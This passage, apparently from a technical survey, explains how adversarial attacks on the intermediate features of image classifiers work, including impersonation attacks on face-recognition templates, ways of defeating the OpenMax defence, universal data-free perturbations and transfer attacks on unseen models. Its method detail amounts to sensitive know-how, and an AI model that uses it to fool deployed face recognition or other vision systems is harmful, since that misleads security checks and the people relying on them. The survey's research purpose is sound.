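The matrix J lists how fast each activation changes with each pixel value at x. They chose the δ that brought the linear approximation based on J as close as possible to the guide's features, within the same pixel limit, and then ran x + δ through the real network. The FC7 distance to the guide never fell below 80 percent of its original value, whereas the ordinary attack reduced it to 12 percent with a pixel limit of 10/255.

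So a single linear map around the source does not explain the attack. The result is weaker evidence against linearity in a looser sense, because the networks in these tests consist largely of linear pieces joined together. An optimiser that recomputes its gradients after every step can follow the network from one piece to the next. The linearised attack cannot do this because it computes its gradients only once.

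More surprisingly, the attack also worked on an untrained CaffeNet with random weights. When those weights were orthonormal, meaning that the filters were at right angles to one another and equal in length, the attack brought one image's FC7 features as close to another's as it did in the trained network. With ordinary random weights, it needed a larger perturbation to do as well. At the second convolution, the orthonormal network's ratios were 0.10 to 0.14 higher than the trained network's. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the architecture itself may be one cause of the vulnerability. An attacker could then copy activations even in an untrained network, though training would determine what they mean. However, the ratios don't show how far apart the features were before the attack. If random weights map most photographs to similar activations, the attack has less to change.

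Matching did not always succeed. On low-resolution images and handwritten characters, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the pixel limit until traces of the guide became visible. On a copy of CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, matching the class scores worked, but matching FC7 often stopped far from the guide. They suspected that fine-tuning had distorted FC7 so much that Euclidean distance was no longer a useful measure there, but they did not test this. They also left open whether network depth or the type of image matters more.

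All of these networks are convolutional and date from 2015 or earlier. Islam and colleagues later used the same construction on a transformer.

### Matching a template

L-BFGS is slow, which limits its use when an attacker wants many images. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, used simple gradient steps instead. LOTS stands for layerwise origin-target synthesis, and its gradient is:

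η = ∇ₓ ½ ‖t − φ_k(x)‖²

The target t can be any list of activations and need not come from a single image. At each step the attacker divides η by its largest absolute entry and subtracts the result from the image, so no pixel value moves by more than one brightness level out of 255. Unlike PGD, which moves every pixel by the same amount, LOTS moves some much less than others. The attacker then rounds a copy of the image to whole brightness levels and checks whether the copy succeeds. If it doesn't, the next step starts from the unrounded version, so small changes can build up.

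Rozsa and colleagues tested this kind of attack on face recognition systems, which often discard the classifier and compare deep features with a stored template for each person. They built templates for 2,622 people by averaging the features of up to 50 photographs of each. They then altered photographs of twelve people to try to make each one pass as every other person in the collection. Every attempt succeeded against systems that compared features. About 98 percent succeeded against the original classifier, and the failures involved much the same targets regardless of who was impersonating them.

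Rozsa and colleagues concluded that systems based on features are easier to attack than classifiers, but the comparison isn't quite even. The feature-based systems accepted any face within a set distance of the template, and the researchers had set that distance so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would pass. At that rate, an unaltered face already matches two or three of the 2,622 templates by chance. To fool the classifier, by contrast, the altered face had to score higher for the target than for everyone else.

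The attack also had no fixed limit on how much it could change the pixels. It stopped at the first success, or after 500 steps without one. Rozsa and colleagues then measured how visible the changes were with a similarity score, where 1 means identical. For the six people from outside the dataset, the score averaged about 0.99 on the feature-based systems.

The choice of target mattered most against OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that can label an input "unknown". OpenMax stores the average activation vector of each class and treats an input as suspect when its vector is far from those averages. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) attacked a GoogLeNet that used OpenMax. They started with eight photographs and four unrecognisable images, and tried to make the network classify each as every other class in turn.

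They first used an artificial target that no photograph would produce, with a score of 100 for the desired class and −100 for all the others. The success rate ranged from 64.5 percent, for a picture of a marmot, to 91 percent. It rose to between 94.7 and 100 percent when they aimed at the class averages that OpenMax relies on, so OpenMax was then no harder to fool than ordinary softmax.

These vectors are the scores just before softmax, so the attack on OpenMax is, strictly speaking, an output attack that uses LOTS's matching objective. It is also a simple adaptive attack, because it aims to produce the typical activations that the defence checks for. Rozsa and colleagues expected averages over a few correctly classified images to work almost as well, in which case the attacker would not need OpenMax's stored values.

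### Disrupting every layer

Ganeshan and colleagues designed the Feature Disruptive Attack to work without target features to match. At each position in a layer's grid, it averages the clean image's activations across all channels. It then perturbs the image to weaken activations above that average, which it treats as support for the network's current prediction, and to strengthen those below it. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that not every strong activation supports the prediction, but using the mean worked better than alternatives such as the median.

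The objective for layer k is:

L_k = log ‖below-average activations‖ − log ‖above-average activations‖

The bars mean the square root of the sum of squares, taken over the whole layer for the perturbed image x + δ. The clean image determines each activation's set, which stays the same even if the perturbation changes the activation. The attacker measures activations after each nonlinearity and maximises the sum of L_k over the layers, with the same limit on each pixel as PGD.

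Suppose a layer has one position and four channels, with clean activations of 8, 6, 1 and 0. Their average is 3.75, so the first two channels are above it and the last two are below it.

| | Four activations | Length, first two | Length, last two | L_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8, 6, 1, 0 | 10 | 1 | −2.30 |
| Attacked | 4, 3, 6, 8 | 5 | 10 | 0.69 |

The objective rises by 3.00, the natural logarithm of 20, because the ratio of the two lengths goes from one tenth to two. Doubling all four activations would not change the objective, since both lengths would double. The attack therefore can't succeed just by making a layer more active overall.

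The cosine distance between the two sets of activations is 0.50, the same as in the earlier example where the probe still output "dog". There, the original feature stayed intact and a new one appeared beside it, whereas here the two weakest channels have overtaken the two strongest. That difference may be why pictures reconstructed after the Feature Disruptive Attack lost the original content while those after PGD kept it.

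Ganeshan and colleagues compared the attack with PGD on 5,000 images, using five steps and a budget of 4/255. They measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changed, and how far the old label fell in the ranking of the 1,000 classes, averaged over those images. The PGD figures below are for the version that raises the cross-entropy loss on the original prediction.

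| Network | Fooling rate, PGD | Fooling rate, Feature Disruptive Attack | Old label's rank, PGD | Old label's rank, Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 308 | 455 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.5% | 97.7% | 247 | 380 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 525 | 669 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.2% | 99.6% | 314 | 488 |
| PNASNet-Large | 92.6% | 99.0% | 336 | 512 |

The Feature Disruptive Attack was slightly worse than PGD at changing labels on two networks and better on three, clearly so on the last two. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute PGD's weaker results on the deepest networks to vanishing gradients, in which the signal fades as it travels back from the scores to the pixels. The signal has a shorter path when the objective includes terms in the early layers. If this explanation is right, some of the attack's advantage comes from easier optimisation rather than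 damaged features, and PGD might match it with more steps or a different loss.

The original label's rank after the attack separates the attacks more clearly. If the attacked scores had no relation to the original class, its label would rank about 500th on average. The Feature Disruptive Attack brought the average rank close to 500 on VGG-16, Inception-ResNet-v2 and PNASNet-Large. On Inception-v3 the average was 669, so the network was scoring the original class lower than most others. In principle, a system designed to use this pattern could treat an unusually low score as a clue to the original class.

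No attack was best on every measure. PGD aimed at the least likely class made VGG-16, ResNet-152 and Inception-v3 predict labels that had originally ranked even lower than those produced by the Feature Disruptive Attack. But it left the original label ranked much higher than the Feature Disruptive Attack did, at an average rank of 90 on ResNet-152.

How far the features moved also varied between networks. In ResNet-152's penultimate layer, the Feature Disruptive Attack moved them an average cosine distance of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for the strongest version of PGD. On Inception-v3, it moved them only slightly further than PGD did. A second measure, based on how far activations moved in rank order, was also higher for the Feature Disruptive Attack on Inception-v3, at 19.0 compared with 17.4.

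The attack remained more effective than PGD when the system filtered the image before classification. On Inception-ResNet-v2 with a budget of 16/255, it changed 96 percent of labels after JPEG compression and 71 percent after a median filter, compared with 80 and 50 percent for PGD. It also changed 99.7 percent of labels on two adversarially trained Inception networks, but PGD already changed 91 to 98 percent, so their training had given them little protection.

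The Feature Disruptive Attack did worse than PGD on a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also pushes the network to give an image and its attacked version similar scores. At 8/255 and five steps, the Feature Disruptive Attack changed 80.0 percent of labels, while PGD changed 85.0 percent with the cross-entropy objective and 87.2 percent with the margin objective. At 16/255 and ten steps, the Feature Disruptive Attack changed 94.3 percent, while PGD changed 97.0 percent with cross-entropy and 98.3 percent with the margin objective. At that budget, PGD with cross-entropy also pushed the old label further down, to an average rank of 302, compared with 241 for the Feature Disruptive Attack. Disrupting every layer is therefore not always the strongest way to attack a classifier. It has a clearer advantage when another system reuses the features,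 as in captioning and style transfer.

### One perturbation for every image

An attacker can also disrupt features without seeing any image the network will receive. Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the network's label on most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found such patterns by working through thousands of training images and adjusting the pattern until their labels changed. Fast Feature Fool uses no training images and no labels. It puts the perturbation itself through the network and minimises:

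Loss = −log( l̄₁(δ) × l̄₂(δ) × … × l̄_K(δ) )

Here l̄ᵢ(δ) is the average activation in layer i when the input is δ alone, and K is the number of layers included, normally all the convolutional ones. Minimizing the loss makes the layers fire as strongly as possible. The product keeps the strongest layers from dominating. If one layer averages 1 and another 100, raising the first to 2 doubles the product, while raising the second to 101 increases it by only 1 percent, though both changes would add the same amount to a sum.

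The procedure starts from random noise between −10 and 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. At each step, an optimiser adjusts the pattern to reduce the loss, then clips it back to that range. Many pixels soon reach the limit and can't move further, so every 300 steps Mopuri and colleagues halved all the pattern's values and continued. They used 1,000 held-out images to choose which version to keep. The attacker also needs the network's weights, which contain much of what it learned from the training images.

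On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, Fast Feature Fool's patterns changed 81.6 percent of predicted labels on VGG-F, a small eight-layer network, but only 43.6 percent on the deeper VGG-19. Each pattern took one to about two minutes to make, compared with one to four hours for the method that used images. That method did better when it had 10,000 training images. With 4,000, it did much worse than Fast Feature Fool on VGG-F and CaffeNet, but better on GoogLeNet.

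*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) presents the successor method, which replaces each layer's average activation with the length of its activation vector. This gives more weight to strong activations. The method shrinks the perturbation only when the number of pixels at the limit has stopped growing. It uses 1,000 images from an unrelated dataset to decide when to stop optimizing.

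Mopuri and colleagues also changed what the network receives during the search. In the original method, it receives only the pattern, with values between −10 and 10, but in use the pattern is added to a photograph with values up to 255. The photograph's much stronger signal may suppress the activations the pattern caused on its own. One version of the method therefore adds the pattern to random noise with the average and range of ordinary images, and another adds it to real training images while keeping the same objective. The table gives the percentage of labels changed.

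| Network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | Successor, no data | Successor, image-like noise | Successor, real images | Label-based method, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 12.6 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 80.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.5 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
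| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 75.5 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0 | not given | 29.8 | 37.3 | 66.7 | 84.0 |

With no data, the new objective helped on the first three networks but was slightly worse than Fast Feature Fool on VGG-16 and VGG-19. Knowing the brightness range made a larger difference. Random noise within the same limits changed 8 to 13 percent of labels, so the patterns had a much larger effect than noise alone.

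When Mopuri and colleagues gave the label-based method the same image-like noise in place of photographs, its pattern changed 10.6 percent of GoogLeNet's labels, about as many as random noise. The feature objective's pattern changed 71.4 percent. A pattern made to activate the layers strongly therefore transfers from noise images to photographs far better than one made to change labels. In VGG-16, the relative change in photographs' features grew steadily with depth, much as Liao and colleagues had found for attacks made separately for each image.

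The method is weak against ResNet-152. The pattern made for that network with image-like noise changed 37.3 percent of its labels, while patterns made for the much smaller VGG-F and CaffeNet changed 40.7 and 38.6 percent of them. The first pattern should have done best, since it was designed to activate ResNet-152 itself. Strong activation evidently did not predict damage well in that network, perhaps because its shortcut connections carry the photograph's signal past the disturbed blocks, though Mopuri and colleagues did not test that explanation.

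### Feature attacks and label attacks compared

Sabour and colleagues also compared their attack with the label attack of Szegedy and colleagues in the same network, CaffeNet, where most units are inactive for any given image. For each layer, they divided the number of units active for both the source image and its attacked version by the number active for either.

| Layer of CaffeNet | Overlap after feature matching | Overlap after label attack |
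|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolution | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolution | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

Both attacks changed more of the pattern of active units in deeper layers, but feature matching changed far more of it than the label attack did in every layer. After the label attack, 70 percent of the active units in the fifth convolutional layer were still shared with the source. The label attack's features at FC7 also fitted the Gaussian model of natural neighbours poorly, so a check for typical activations might catch the label attack but miss feature matching.

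The gap in the table probably overstates the effect of the objective, because the label attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen label, while feature matching can use the largest perturbation allowed. Ganeshan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by setting the same limit for all attacks, and the difference ranged from large on ResNet-152 to small on Inception-v3. An attacker with access to the weights can control much of what the deeper layers compute by changing each pixel value by a few percent, but many attacks that succeed in changing the label leave much of the original feature pattern in place.

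## Transfer experiments: middle-layer attacks on unseen classifiers

Ordinary output attacks transfer poorly from a surrogate model to models whose weights the attacker cannot see. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, attacked a ResNet-50 with I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random starting point. At a budget of 8/255, the attack always fooled the ResNet-50 but fooled ten other ImageNet classifiers only 27 percent of the time on average.

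The usual explanation for poor transfer is that the perturbation overfits the surrogate, exploiting details of its last layers that other models lack. The earlier layers of different models may have more in common, since networks trained on similar photographs must all detect edges, textures and parts. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) describe a transition along the network from data-specific to model-specific features, and they expected attacks to transfer best from the layer where it happens.

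Targeting a middle layer also lets the attacker cause a larger change there without changing the pixels more. Larger perturbations generally transfer better, but the perturbation budget limits how much the pixels can change. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* that a middle layer has no such limit, and that two perturbations of the same pixel size can change it by very different amounts.

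### The Intermediate Level Attack

Huang and colleagues' attack refines an adversarial image that another method has already produced. The attacker first runs a baseline attack on the surrogate, such as ten steps of I-FGSM, to get an altered image x′. The attacker then picks a layer k and records how the baseline attack changed its features:

Δ′ = φ_k(x′) − φ_k(x)

Next, the attacker returns to the original image and looks for a new perturbation that moves the features as far as possible along Δ′:

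maximise over δ: (φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(x)) · Δ′, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The search uses the same signed gradient steps and clipping as PGD. The dot product grows as the new feature change gets longer or points more nearly along Δ′, so the attacker can trade one for the other. Suppose the layer has two features and the baseline attack changed them by Δ′ = (3, 4). Doubling that change to (6, 8) gives a product of 50. A change of (12, 6) gives 60, although it points about 27 degrees away from Δ′.

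Huang and colleagues tested the Intermediate Level Attack on CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracies of about 95 percent, using a perturbation budget of about 4/255. They compared 20 steps of I-FGSM with ten steps of a baseline attack followed by ten steps of the Intermediate Level Attack. The table gives each network's accuracy on adversarial images made with ResNet18 as the surrogate, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

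| Network attacked | After I-FGSM | After the Intermediate Level Attack |
|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 44.4% | 27.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.8% | 27.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% |
| ResNet18 (the surrogate) | 3.3% | 7.6% |

The attack became much stronger on the unseen networks and slightly weaker on the surrogate, as the overfitting explanation predicts. The gain was even larger on ImageNet. In Guo and colleagues' test with ten unseen networks, the Intermediate Level Attack raised the average success rate at 8/255 from 27 to 60 percent.

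Huang and colleagues also tried an objective with separate terms for the length and direction of the feature change. It lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, and the best balance between the terms differed for each model.

### Which layer to attack

An attacker with no access to the target cannot test layers on it, so Huang and colleagues looked for a rule that uses only the surrogate. They attacked each candidate layer in turn and measured, at every layer, the ratio of the new feature change's length to the baseline's. Attacks on many of the layers produced a peak in this ratio, and the rule is to choose the last layer whose attack still does.

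For ResNet18, this layer was the output of the third of its four groups of blocks. With I-FGSM as the baseline, the rule found the best layer for three of the four surrogates. For GoogLeNet, the best layer was much earlier than the one the rule chose, but the attacked networks' accuracy was at most 1.3 points higher with the rule's choice. The exact layer is not critical in every network. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, found that even the worst of the first 13 layers of a VGG-19 gave better transfer than the baseline attack.

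To explain why late-middle layers work best, Huang and colleagues estimated an ideal transfer direction from perturbations that fooled all four of their CIFAR-10 networks at once. The feature change caused by I-FGSM, Δ′, pointed closer to this direction in deeper layers, so it is a better guide there. When they used the shared perturbation as the guide instead, the attack improved most in early layers, where Δ′ had been the poorest guide.

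They argue that another effect takes over close to the output, where the rest of the surrogate is so nearly linear that following Δ′ means following the surrogate's own decision boundary, which differs from the one other models share. They tested this by adding three layers near the end of ResNet18. The attack lost less strength in the late layers when the added layers included nonlinearities. But the nonlinearities also weakened the attack earlier in the network, so the experiment did not isolate the effect.

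### Learning the direction from the whole attack

The Intermediate Level Attack uses only the end point of the baseline attack. Li and colleagues recorded the feature change h_t and the loss l_t at every step t, and then fitted a linear function that predicts the loss from the feature change:

minimise over w: Σₜ (w · h_t − l_t)² + λ‖w‖²

The weights w then replace Δ′ in the attack. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because there are far more features than recorded steps. When λ is very large, w points along the sum of the recorded changes, each weighted by its loss. With only one recorded change, this reduces to the Intermediate Level Attack.

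The baseline attack, I-FGSM, transferred better by itself when it ran for more steps. Unexpectedly, both the regression method and the Intermediate Level Attack worked better when guided by ten steps of I-FGSM than by 100. Li and colleagues suggest that the early steps overfit the surrogate less.

Guo and colleagues later compared the methods on the same ten networks and tested a version of the regression that divides the feature change by its length, so that a longer change does not score higher. The table gives average success rates.

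| Budget | I-FGSM | Intermediate Level Attack | Regression | Regression, length not rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.7% | 27.3% | 30.6% | 14.4% |
| 8/255 | 27.5% | 60.0% | 63.4% | 25.7% |
| 16/255 | 48.4% | 87.5% | 88.6% | 31.5% |

Regression adds a few points at the smaller perturbation budgets and almost nothing at 16/255. The Intermediate Level Attack had already achieved most of the improvement over I-FGSM, and most of that improvement disappears when the attacker no longer tries to increase the magnitude of the feature change.

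A long feature change in a poorly chosen direction can fool unseen networks less often than a shorter one in a better direction. Guo and colleagues also fitted the regression to random perturbations of the image instead of the steps of an attack. At 8/255, the resulting attacks moved the features an average of 2,078 units, compared with 1,921 for I-FGSM, but fooled the unseen networks at most 21 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for I-FGSM.

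### Perturbation decay

Letting the feature change drift away from the guide Δ′ weakens transfer. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between the final feature change and the guide on a CIFAR-10 network, much as in the two-feature example. Among feature changes with the same projection onto the guide, those that deviated more from it caused a lower loss on the target model.

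Their method has no separate guide. Let g be the part of the surrogate after layer k. The attacker solves:

maximise over δ: L( g( φ_k(x) + (φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(x)) / γ ), y )

With γ = 10, the later layers receive only a tenth of the feature change that the perturbation causes. The attacker must therefore find a perturbation that would do harm even with its feature change cut to a tenth, and then uses it at full strength. With γ = 1, the method is an ordinary output attack. Because g is not linear, a feature change ten times as large will not necessarily cause ten times the loss.

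On ImageNet, perturbation decay fooled 13 target models an average of 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 47.0 percent for the improved regression method. Both attacks used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Because the regression method already made random changes to the images, Li and colleagues added random noise to perturbation decay to keep the comparison fair.

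Perturbation decay averaged 53.1 percent even when Li and colleagues applied it after the first layer, which fits poorly with the idea that these attacks work by reaching shared middle features. Applying it there comes fairly close to computing the gradient on a nearly unaltered photograph, since the first layer is simple and the rest of the network receives only a fraction of the change.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation, based on gradients. In ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, the surrogate's and target's gradients grew less aligned after the first few steps of I-FGSM. Perturbation decay kept them better aligned, perhaps because the surrogate's prediction stays closer to the target's when the surrogate receives less altered features. If so, part of the advantage of middle-layer attacks may come from better-aligned gradients rather than shared features.

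### Imitating a class instead of a photograph

Making an unseen model output a chosen label is much harder than making it misclassify an image. Sabour and colleagues' images, which matched the features of a guide image, fooled other networks about half the time but rarely made them output the guide's class. A 2019 method that also copied the features of a single photograph had little success on ImageNet.

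For the Feature Distribution Attack, Inkawhich and colleagues replaced the photograph with a model of the whole class. They trained a small network on one layer's activations to estimate the probability that those activations came from a given class, such as "goose". The attacker then solves:

maximise over δ: p(target class | φ_k(x + δ)) + η · ‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(x)‖ / ‖φ_k(x)‖

The last term rewards moving the features far from where they started. Inkawhich and colleagues gave it a weight η of only one millionth, so it probably matters mainly after the class probability is close to 1 and its gradient has almost vanished. Even so, on images made with a ResNet-50 at 16/255, adding the term raised the rate at which a DenseNet-121 output the chosen class from 12.6 to 24.3 percent. The rate was 2.9 percent for an output attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to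 the next.

For both target networks, the best layer to attack in ResNet-50 was the fifth of the six blocks in its third group. Just after this block, the small classifiers' predictions began to agree much more with ResNet-50's own output, which is consistent with a transition to model-specific features. Results also depended heavily on the surrogate. With VGG-19, attacks on even the best layer produced the chosen class only 2.3 percent of the time.

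In a follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox*, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked several layers at once and added the surrogate's ordinary output loss to the attack objective. Each row below covers 75,000 attacks made with a ResNet-50 surrogate and tested on a DenseNet-121.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Output attack with momentum | 44.7% | 3.0% |
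| Feature Distribution Attack, one layer | 90.3% | 19.4% |
| One layer and output loss | 84.4% | 40.3% |
| Five layers | 94.2% | 38.6% |
| Five layers and output loss | 90.9% | 57.9% |

Adding the output loss to the one-layer attack doubled its success at producing the chosen class. The last layers evidently contain information that transfers, at least between models with the same 1,000 labels.

The results changed when the surrogate and target had different labels. In one test, the surrogate classified images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the target used 15 broad categories. The five-layer attack produced the chosen category 45.5 percent of the time. Adding the output loss reduced this to 36.3 percent, and the output attack alone succeeded 3.3 percent of the time.

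Inkawhich and colleagues also trained networks on separate sets of photographs. One network learned "bird" from species such as jays and magpies, and the other from species such as robins and chickadees. The attack on five layers and the output still produced the chosen category 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 11.7 percent for the attack on the output alone. These tests are the strongest evidence here for shared features, because the two networks had no training images in common. But both were convolutional networks trained on parts of ImageNet, so they may have been more alike than two unrelated commercial systems would be.

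### Weighting features by importance

Many features in a layer have little to do with the label, and an attacker who disrupts them may waste part of the perturbation budget. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2025) reports that Wu and colleagues focused on the features a model attends to most, because other architectures are likely to use them too.

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (2021) estimates a weight for each activation from the gradient of the correct class's score. A single gradient contains a lot of noise specific to the surrogate, so the method averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random pixels removed. The attacker then minimises:

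Σᵢ wᵢ φ_k(x + δ)ᵢ

This weakens activations that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it. The Feature Disruptive Attack had a similar aim but treated above-average activations as supporting the prediction. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (2022) estimates each activation's importance by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, so it measures the activation's contribution over the whole path instead of its effect at one point.

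In Li and colleagues' comparison at 8/255, the Neuron Attribution-based Attack averaged 46.4 percent, close to the regression method's 47.0 percent and well below perturbation decay. Against four robust models, it did best of all the earlier methods they tested but averaged only 20.5 percent.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

If transfer depends on shared features, it should weaken when the target has a very different architecture. The table groups results from the same comparison by target type. The seven older convolutional networks include a second ResNet-50 with different weights, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

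| Attack from ResNet-50, 8/255 | Seven older convolutional networks | ConvNeXt | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.4% | 9.7% | 4.3% |
| Output attack with random resizing | 72.6% | 29.8% | 13.2% |
| Neuron Attribution-based Attack | 74.4% | 19.9% | 10.3% |
| Regression | 71.6% | 30.3% | 14.3% |
| Perturbation decay | 81.9% | 44.5% | 23.5% |

Every attack lost most of its strength on the transformers. The attacks also did much worse on ConvNeXt than on the older convolutional networks, so attention cannot be the only reason. Differences in training may also matter.

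The choice of surrogate can narrow this gap. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used ten architectures as both surrogates and targets. Transformers generally made better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks for attacks that change the loss or the way gradients flow through the model, including feature attacks.

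More recent tests show that output attacks can also transfer between architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and tested the images on four transformers. On average, I-FGSM fooled the transformers 12 percent of the time, and the Gradient Relevance Attack, an output attack that combines each gradient with gradients at nearby points, fooled them 63 percent of the time. The latter's success rate ranged from 46 percent on the standard vision transformer to 73 percent on Visformer, and was 82 to 85 percent on three convolutional networks. The budget is twice that of the table above and the target models differ, so these figures don't show whether the attack is better than perturbation decay.

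### Disputes over the comparisons

Many papers compare a new feature attack with plain I-FGSM, which is easy to beat. In the table, an output attack that only adds random resizing and padding of the image averages 46.9 percent over all 13 targets, about the same as the regression method (47.0 percent) and the Neuron Attribution-based Attack (46.4 percent). Of the feature attacks in that comparison, only perturbation decay does clearly better than this output attack.

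In their benchmark, Li and colleagues argue that a new loss should be tested on top of a strong optimiser, since otherwise random changes to the image may have provided the same benefit. They searched combinations of such changes and recommend the best one as a common starting point. Adding more changes usually helped, but scaling the images or mixing them with other images made the best combination slightly weaker.

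They also found that earlier papers often skipped the resizing and cropping that classifiers normally apply to an image. Restoring these steps raised the targets' average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.2 to 87.8 percent. The difference is small, but it means the earlier tests somewhat overstated how effective the attacks were.

Success rates also depend on which images are counted. Li and colleagues used only photographs that every target classified correctly before the attack, while Wang and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a success. Their adversarially trained target had an error rate of 39.7 percent under I-FGSM and 40.0 percent under a single gradient step, even though most other defences in the test had much lower rates. This target probably made many of those errors before the attack.

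A more serious objection concerns targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2021), Zhao, Liu and Larson argued that targeted output attacks had looked weak largely because researchers stopped them too early. With hundreds of steps and a loss that directly raises the chosen class's score, simple output attacks rivalled much more elaborate methods. Inkawhich and colleagues allowed only ten steps in their multi-layer comparison, so their table probably overstates the advantage of attacking features. Wang and colleagues now allow 300 steps for targeted attacks. It is less clear that extra steps would make output attacks competitive when the surrogate and the target have different labels, because the surrogate's output then has no exact counterpart in the target.

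### Why these attacks reach the output when probe attacks did not

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that fooling a linear probe on a middle layer had little effect on the probes on late layers. The attacks in this section also target middle layers, yet they change the final labels of networks the attacker has never seen.

One possible reconciliation, inferred and not measured, is that the two kinds of attack move the features by very different amounts. A probe fails as soon as the features cross its boundary, and small coordinated changes to many thousands of activations can be enough to cross it. The Intermediate Level Attack instead keeps lengthening the feature change until it has used the whole pixel budget. The regression results support this explanation, since success at 8/255 fell from 63 to 26 percent when the objective did not reward a longer change. Removing the distance term from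 the Feature Distribution Attack also reduced the errors it caused on the DenseNet-121 from 83 to 56 percent.

The direction in which an attack moves the features probably matters too. The Intermediate Level Attack takes its direction from an attack on the final scores, so the surrogate's later layers must respond to it. A probe's weights may instead give a direction that has little effect on later layers. The random-direction experiment shows that moving the features a long way is not enough if the direction is unsuitable.

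Inkawhich and colleagues made the closest measurements, using their small classifiers much like probes to track the chosen class through the network. When they attacked an early layer, the probability of that class rose sharply there but much less in deeper layers, which resembles the probe result. In the follow-up study, attacks on middle layers also lost much of their effect on the chosen class in the last few layers, unless the attacker included the output loss. Making a middle layer's features look like those of a goose therefore does not ensure that the network will output "goose".

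But the early-layer attacks still caused many other errors in the final output, whereas Fort and Lakshminarayanan's late probes mostly remained correct. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Inkawhich and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and rewarded distance directly. ImageNet also has many similar classes that a network can confuse, while CIFAR-10 has only ten classes in total. A direct test would use one network, push its features past a middle probe's boundary by increasing amounts, and record when the late probes begin to fail.

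## Tests on other tasks and shared encoders

A perturbation that corrupts features should degrade the performance of every system that uses them, whatever its task. Researchers have tested this prediction on captioning, object detection, image retrieval and commercial multimodal models.

### Captions and style transfer

Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a program that captions photographs. Its developers had fine-tuned an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet for captioning, over two million steps at a low learning rate. Ganeshan and colleagues computed their perturbations on the original ImageNet classifier, using ten steps and a budget of 8/255, then gave the altered photographs to the captioner.

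The table gives two scores. CIDEr is higher when a caption shares word sequences, especially distinctive ones, with captions that people wrote. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the captions mention.

| Input to the captioner | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 103.2 | 18.1 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 48.0 | 9.6 |
| PGD, least likely class | 47.1 | 9.5 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 4.9 | 2.0 |
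| White noise instead of a photograph | 2.8 | 1.0 |

After the Feature Disruptive Attack, which disturbs the activations in every layer, the captions were barely better than captions of pure noise. PGD more than halved the CIDEr score, so an attack on the label also damages some of the information the captioner uses, but the captions still conveyed much of the image's content.

The two attacks moved Inception-v3's penultimate features almost equally far, yet the caption scores differ by a factor of ten, so how far features move is a poor guide to the harm to another task. Fine-tuning may explain part of the gap, since a perturbation fitted to the end of one classifier could become less effective once the weights change. When Ganeshan and colleagues used the captioner's own weights, PGD lowered CIDEr from 94.9 on that test's clean images to 31.7. The Feature Disruptive Attack lowered it to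 4.1, only slightly lower than without those weights.

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, and the original method uses a classifier's features to decide what content to preserve. In examples from Ganeshan and colleagues, photographs altered by PGD produced normal results, while those altered by the Feature Disruptive Attack lost their content. The attack also disrupted a later method, in which one network repaints the photograph in a single pass. That network produces no class scores, so PGD in its usual form can't attack it, though an attacker could still run PGD on the difference between the output pictures. The evidence is also limited to a handful of images, with no measure of damage. For both reasons, style transfer is weaker evidence for the attack than captioning is.

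### Flattening a feature map

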